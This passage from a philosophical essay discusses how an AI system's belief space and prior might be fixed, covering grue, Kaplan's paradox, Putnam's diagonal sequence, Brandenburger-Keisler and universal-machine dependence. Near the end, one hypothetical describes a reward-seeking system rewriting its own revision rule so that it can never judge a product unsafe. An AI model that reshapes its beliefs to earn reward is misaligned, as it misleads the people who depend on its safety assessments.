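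The best reply is to choose a better candidate for the subject. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. He attributes "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to this entity. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison of it to an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though many machines around the world run it. Zakharova could answer that a shopping cart persists without having any beliefs about itself. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers deals mostly with the mechanics and leaves out experience. But a thread at least gives "this conversation" something definite to refer to, and a system can act on that whether or not it has experiences.

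One could also drop the requirement that the subject last. A centred world needs only a position at a single time, and Zakharova acknowledges that some people would accept a subject that exists for one *forward pass*, a single run of the network that produces one token. A 300-token reply would then contain 300 positions, which changes the count again. It would also be hard to say whose belief "I am on server 2" is, because the sentence takes several tokens to write and none of these subjects lasts long enough to finish it.

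## Can any principle fix the belief space?

The list of positions a chatbot might occupy can have one entry or 300, depending on what one takes the chatbot to be. A designer might hope for a principle that settles such questions. The proposals for AI systems rely, explicitly or implicitly, on five requirements. A belief space should contain the truth, not depend on how anyone describes the possibilities, include reasoners like the system itself, let the system learn, and be no larger than the system's decisions need.

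The requirement that the belief space contain the truth is a reason to keep adding possibilities, but it doesn't determine when to stop. It also doesn't determine how much weight each possibility gets, except that the true one must get some.

A short list of possibilities works only for decisions that someone has foreseen. Suppose a technician can either restart a broken website's server or leave it alone. The technician needs only two possibilities, "a restart fixes the site" and "it doesn't", which together cover every cause of the fault. If a customer asks the next morning whether an intruder stole her data, neither possibility helps to answer her.

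A system that will meet rivals or copies of itself needs a belief space that includes reasoners like itself. Reflective oracles make this possible in theory, but real computers don't have them.

Requiring that a prior allow learning doesn't select a single prior, because many priors allow it. After seeing a thousand green emeralds, a system whose prior favours constancy will be confident that the next one is green, while a system whose prior favours a change to blue at the 1,001st will be equally confident that it is blue.

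### Learning requires a preferred description

Learning also conflicts with independence from description. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Suppose we write 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. Someone else writes 0 for a grue emerald and 1 for one that isn't grue, where "grue" means green for the first three emeralds and blue from the fourth on. Four green emeralds are 0000 in our notation and 0001 in his.

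If the probabilities don't depend on the notation, 0000 and 0001 must be equally probable. Other words like "grue" swap the colours at other places, so by the same argument all 16 strings of four bits have probability 1/16. After three green emeralds, the probability that the fourth is green is (1/16) / (2/16) = 1/2. With longer strings, the probability that the next emerald is green is still 1/2 after a thousand green ones, so the system never learns to predict the next colour from those it has seen.

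A system that learns must therefore treat some descriptions as better than others. One could require independence only from harmless changes of description, such as from feet to inches, but people disagree about which changes are harmless, as the cube factory example showed.

### Kaplan's argument about sole thoughts

The philosopher David Kaplan raised a problem for trying to make sure a belief space contains the truth by listing every possible world. He argued that there can be no set of all possible worlds if a proposition is a set of worlds and if, for every proposition, there is a possible world in which a certain person, at a certain moment, is thinking that proposition and nothing else. Lindström, a philosopher who has analysed the argument, calls the second assumption the *Principle of Plenitude*.

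If there were three worlds, there would be 2³ = 8 propositions. In each world, at most one proposition can be the person's only thought at that moment, so eight propositions would need eight worlds. But eight worlds yield 256 propositions, and adding more worlds widens the gap. Georg Cantor proved that every set, even an infinite one, has more subsets than members, so having infinitely many worlds doesn't solve the problem.

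We can also derive the contradiction directly. Let D be the set of worlds in which the person's sole thought is false. D is a proposition, so there must be a world d in which D is the person's sole thought. If D is true in d, then the person's sole thought there is false, and that thought is D, so D is false in d. If D is false in d, then the person's sole thought there is false, so d belongs to D, and D is true in d.

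One response is to give up the assumption. In *Worlds and Propositions Set Free*, Bueno, Menzel and Zalta (2014) conclude that the central premise is at fault and that there is no genuine paradox. Kaplan himself preferred to sort propositions into orders, so that no statement about "all propositions" covers every order. D concerns the truth of thoughts of a given order, so it belongs to a higher order and isn't one of the thoughts it describes.

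The argument is less of a problem for an AI system's belief space. Kolmogorov's rules don't require every set of worlds to be an event. The thoughts a program can express are finite strings of symbols, and an infinite list of worlds can include a world for each string. But then the program can't express D, so even this space contains a fact about the program's thinking that the program can't think.

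### Putnam's diagonal sequence

A more modest list would contain every world that a computer could simulate. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable prediction method can learn all of them. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) presents the proof as a procedure for constructing a sequence of bits. The first bit is a 0. Each later bit is a 1 if the prediction method, run on the bits so far, gives a 1 a probability below 1/2, and a 0 otherwise.

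Suppose the method estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2), a rule that goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace.

| Bits so far | Probability of a 1 | Next bit | Probability the method gave to that bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Applied to Laplace's rule, the recipe produces the simple alternating pattern 010101…, but the rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2. Each new bit therefore at least halves the probability of the whole string, so the infinite sequence has probability zero. The designer could add "0 and 1 in turn" to the method's hypotheses, but the improved method is also computable, so the recipe produces another sequence to which the new method gives probability zero.

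Two of the requirements therefore conflict. The program that prints the sequence runs a copy of the prediction method. This means a computable system can't give weight to every computable world, because some of those worlds contain a copy of the system and do the opposite of what it predicts. Solomonoff's predictor can learn all computable sequences only because it is uncomputable.

Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a single rule for turning any body of data into a rational degree of confidence in a prediction. *Universal Prediction* (Sterkenburg, 2018) distinguishes two things one might want from such a rule. A *universally reliable* method predicts almost as well as someone could who knew what process was producing the data. A *universally optimal* method predicts almost as well as any other method, whatever the data.

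Putnam's sequence rules out both for computable methods. A program that prints the sequence predicts it perfectly, while the method the sequence was built to defeat loses at least one bit at every step after the first. But a computable method can do almost as well as every method on a fixed list of methods it can run. A logical inductor goes further and eventually learns every provable pattern that an efficient program can produce. The sequence that defeats it must take longer to compute than those patterns.

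### A belief that Ann can't have

Brandenburger and Keisler found a related limit for reasoners who have beliefs about each other in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*. In their models, Ann and Bob each have a set of possible states, and each player's state specifies which of the other's states that player considers possible. A player *believes* a statement if it is true in every state the player considers possible. A player *assumes* a statement if it is true in those states and no others. An assumption is therefore a player's strongest belief, which implies all the others.

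Let D be the statement "Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong". D is true when, in every state Ann considers possible for Bob, he rules out her actual state. Brandenburger and Keisler show that Ann can't believe that Bob assumes D.

To see why, suppose she does believe it.

- If D is true of Ann, then Bob, who considers possible exactly the states in which D is true, doesn't rule out her actual state. His assumption isn't wrong, so D is false.
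- If D is false, Ann considers possible at least one state in which Bob doesn't rule out her actual state. But Bob assumes D there, so the only states he leaves open are ones in which D is true. D is therefore true of Ann.

A model is *complete* for a language if a player can assume every statement about the other player that the language can express and that is true in at least one state. Brandenburger and Keisler prove that no model is complete for a language that has the ordinary logical words "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some" and can describe which states each player considers possible. In every model, at least one of six short statements, such as "Bob rules out nothing", is true in some state but can't be assumed. If the players can think about every set of states, counting is enough to show that no model is complete. With three states each, there are seven non-empty sets of the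 other player's states, but a player assumes only one set in each state, so at least four sets are never assumed.

Complete models exist for some languages without "not". *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) explains why by restating the theorem as a positive result. In a complete model, for any operation on statements that the language can express, some statement has the same truth value before and after the operation. "Not" changes the truth value of every statement, so the language of a complete model can't express it. Probabilities also avoid this problem, because replacing p with 1 − p leaves 1/2 unchanged. A reflective oracle's random answers rely on this.

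Two AI systems that model each other can therefore have a belief space that covers every statement in a restricted language. Brandenburger and Keisler leave open whether any such language is rich enough to express the ideas that the standard results of game theory rely on, such as "Ann believes that Bob is rational".

### How much the universal machine matters

These theorems limit what a belief space can contain, but they don't determine which one to use. The universal prior is the strongest candidate for a neutral choice, but its weights depend on which universal machine runs the programs. Its defenders reply that changing the machine changes the probabilities by at most a constant factor.

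The proof is short. Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can simulate any machine, there is a string of c bits that makes U behave like V from then on. If a program q of length l(q) makes V print x, then those c bits followed by q make U print x, and this longer program has weight 2^(−c − l(q)). Adding up the weights of all such programs gives

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × M_V(x).

If V needs d bits to simulate U, the same argument gives M_V(x) ≥ 2^(−d) × M_U(x). Together,

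2^(−c) ≤ M_U(x) / M_V(x) ≤ 2^d.

The numbers c and d stay the same however long x becomes. Neth explains that this is why two such priors, once normalised, almost surely converge to the same predictions as the data accumulate.

But the constant can be enormous. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, considers a string s of a million random bits. An ordinary machine gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if its input is 0, and runs the ordinary machine on the rest of the input if the first bit is 1. This machine is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

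A much smaller constant can still matter to a system that has limited data. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the only rival hypothesis is that it is fair. On one machine the two hypotheses have equally short programs, while on another the true one's program is 1,000 bits longer. Each toss favours the true hypothesis by about 0.029 bits on average, so a system that uses the second machine needs about 34,000 tosses before it finds the two equally probable. If it has to bet after 100 tosses, it will still be practically certain that the coin is fair.

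*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the choice of universal machine matters only for short sequences, and that a designer can lengthen the sequence by putting existing scientific knowledge before the new data. This helps if the machine is reasonable. But a designer could also build a machine with a one-bit program that prints all that knowledge followed by any prediction she likes. The extra data can't rule out such a machine, so she still needs a reason to choose a different one.

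### Müller's search for a natural machine

Müller tried to find that reason in 2010, years before he proposed algorithmic idealism. His second machine needs only one extra bit to simulate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million extra bits to simulate the second. He suggested that unnatural machines are generally hard to simulate, and that this could determine how much weight to give each machine.

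He imagined a random walk through the universal machines. After a machine reads one bit, it may process the rest of its input as a different machine would. Each random bit therefore moves the walk from one machine to the next, except that the walk skips any move to a machine that isn't universal. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine converged in the long run, those shares would be the machines' weights. Averaging the machines' universal priors with these weights would then give a prior that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

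Müller proved that the shares don't settle down. He constructed an endless chain of universal machines in which the first passes control to the second with probability 1/2, the second to the third with probability 3/4, the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The probability of staying on the chain forever is

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × … ≈ 0.289.

A walk that starts at the first machine therefore has at least a 29% chance of never returning to it. Müller compared the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly simulates a slightly altered copy of itself.

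Some smaller collections of machines give stable weights, but Müller found a second problem. Any computable renaming of strings, such as swapping 0s and 1s, can be applied to everything the machines print. The renamed machines simulate one another exactly as the originals did, so their weights are equally stable, and the method gives no reason to prefer either collection. If a collection contains all of its renamed versions, every string must have the same probability as infinitely many others, and those equal probabilities can't add up to 1.

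Renaming also has a physical meaning. A physicist can record the state of a gas by listing the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and the two orders give different strings. Müller concluded that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail because it will face this ambiguity. His proofs cover only his own method, and the general argument may not apply if someone has an independent reason to prefer one encoding. In the later *Law without law*, he fixes an arbitrary universal machine and relies on the constant-factor bound.

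### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of the universal prior can't use both of their standard answers to objections. They answer the objection that the prior depends on the machine by saying that all versions converge, and the objection that no computer can calculate it by saying that a computer can approximate it.

The convergence proof requires the two priors to give probability zero to the same events. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and for two approximations these may be different sequences. Suppose prior A treats every bit as a fair coin toss, while prior B gives probability 1/2 to that hypothesis and 1/2 to "0s forever". If the data are all 0s, B's probability for "0s forever" exceeds 0.999999 after 20 bits while A's stays at zero, and each further 0 increases the disagreement.

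If we accepted only approximations that agree about which events have probability zero, they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences, and the universal prior was supposed to exclude none.

Neth considers the reply that an agent's real beliefs follow the uncomputable prior, and that the approximations are only tools for working out those beliefs. He doubts that a physical agent can have such beliefs, since it seems able to represent and act on only a computable prior. His argument shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not that two practical approximations will disagree about tomorrow's weather. A designer who relies on them agreeing still has to test this, because the theorem about the ideal prior doesn't cover them.

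### One prior for every reasoner

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will, Aaronson (2013) doubts that all rational agents should share a prior. He examines two arguments that they should.

According to one argument for common priors, Alice would have had Bob's prior if she had been born as Bob, and a rational person shouldn't let the accident of her birth affect her beliefs about the universe. Aaronson answers that Alice and Bob also need to agree on who they might have been. If Alice includes all humans and Bob includes only humans who understand probability theory, they can both reason this way and still end up with different priors. Requiring them to use the same reference class would assume the shared viewpoint that the argument was meant to establish.

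The other argument is that everyone should use the universal prior. Aaronson accepts that a predictor using it learns almost as fast as possible, but he distinguishes a predictor that has to work out the right probabilities from one that starts with them. Before it works them out, the predictor can make as many serious mistakes as there are bits in the true program, and it can never confirm that it has found that program.

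To show how large this number can be, Aaronson supposes that a human brain takes 10¹⁴ bits to describe, about one per synapse. Spread over 80 years, that is roughly 40,000 bits per second, so a person could keep surprising the predictor for a lifetime. He concludes that some uncertainty may be Knightian, and that a set of distributions may represent it better than any single prior. An infra-Bayesian designer would agree, but would still have to choose which distributions to include.

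### Letting the system revise its own space

If no principle fixes the belief space in advance, perhaps it doesn't need to be fixed. A system could start with a rough list of possibilities and change it as it learns, much as *Defeasible Decisions* recommends for small worlds. For example, physicists in 1800 had not considered worlds that follow general relativity, and later physicists added them.

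Something has to govern changes to the belief space, and the system's own estimate of what it would gain from them is a poor guide. When the diagnostic program assigned probability 1 to the disk being full, it would have estimated no benefit from looking for other causes.

A rule could instead change the belief space when the system predicts badly. A statistical test would have shown that something was wrong with the list used by the system with the 90% coin, but it wouldn't have supplied a better hypothesis. If the system adopts whichever hypothesis fits the data best, it will choose "exactly these results had to happen", which fits any data perfectly. Penalising longer hypotheses would prevent this, but a hypothesis's length depends on the language it is written in. The system could also assign probabilities to all the lists it might adopt, but those lists would then form a larger belief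 space that somebody has to choose.

Putnam's argument also applies to a program that revises its list by a fixed, computable rule. Such a program is still a single computable prediction method, so it fails to predict some computable sequence, however often it revises. Suggestions from engineers can help because they come from outside the program, but the engineers then partly control the revisions.

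If the system can also rewrite the rule, it might change it to suit its goals. For example, a system that earns rewards for approving products could merge "safe" and "unsafe" into one possibility, after which no evidence could convince it that a product is unsafe. The wiki article by Bensinger and others lists "epistemic stability under self-modification" separately from the problems specific to naturalized induction.

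Defenders of revision can answer that nobody, including scientists, has the guarantee these objections require. A scientist needs habits that catch the mistakes she actually makes, not a rule that works in every computable world. She can also correct those habits, one at a time, while relying on her other beliefs. On this view, justification can stop wherever there is currently no reason for doubt. Different people may end up with different lists, but a subjective Bayesian can accept that. Neth quotes Savage, who said that his theory doesn't guarantee agreement even among honest people who communicate freely, and that this "does not distress" him.

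This is a reasonable account of how people manage without a perfect list of possibilities. It helps the designer of an AI system less, because the designer has to decide which possibilities the system starts with, when it should stop trusting them and where it should look for new ones. Two systems designed with different answers may keep disagreeing no matter how much evidence they share.
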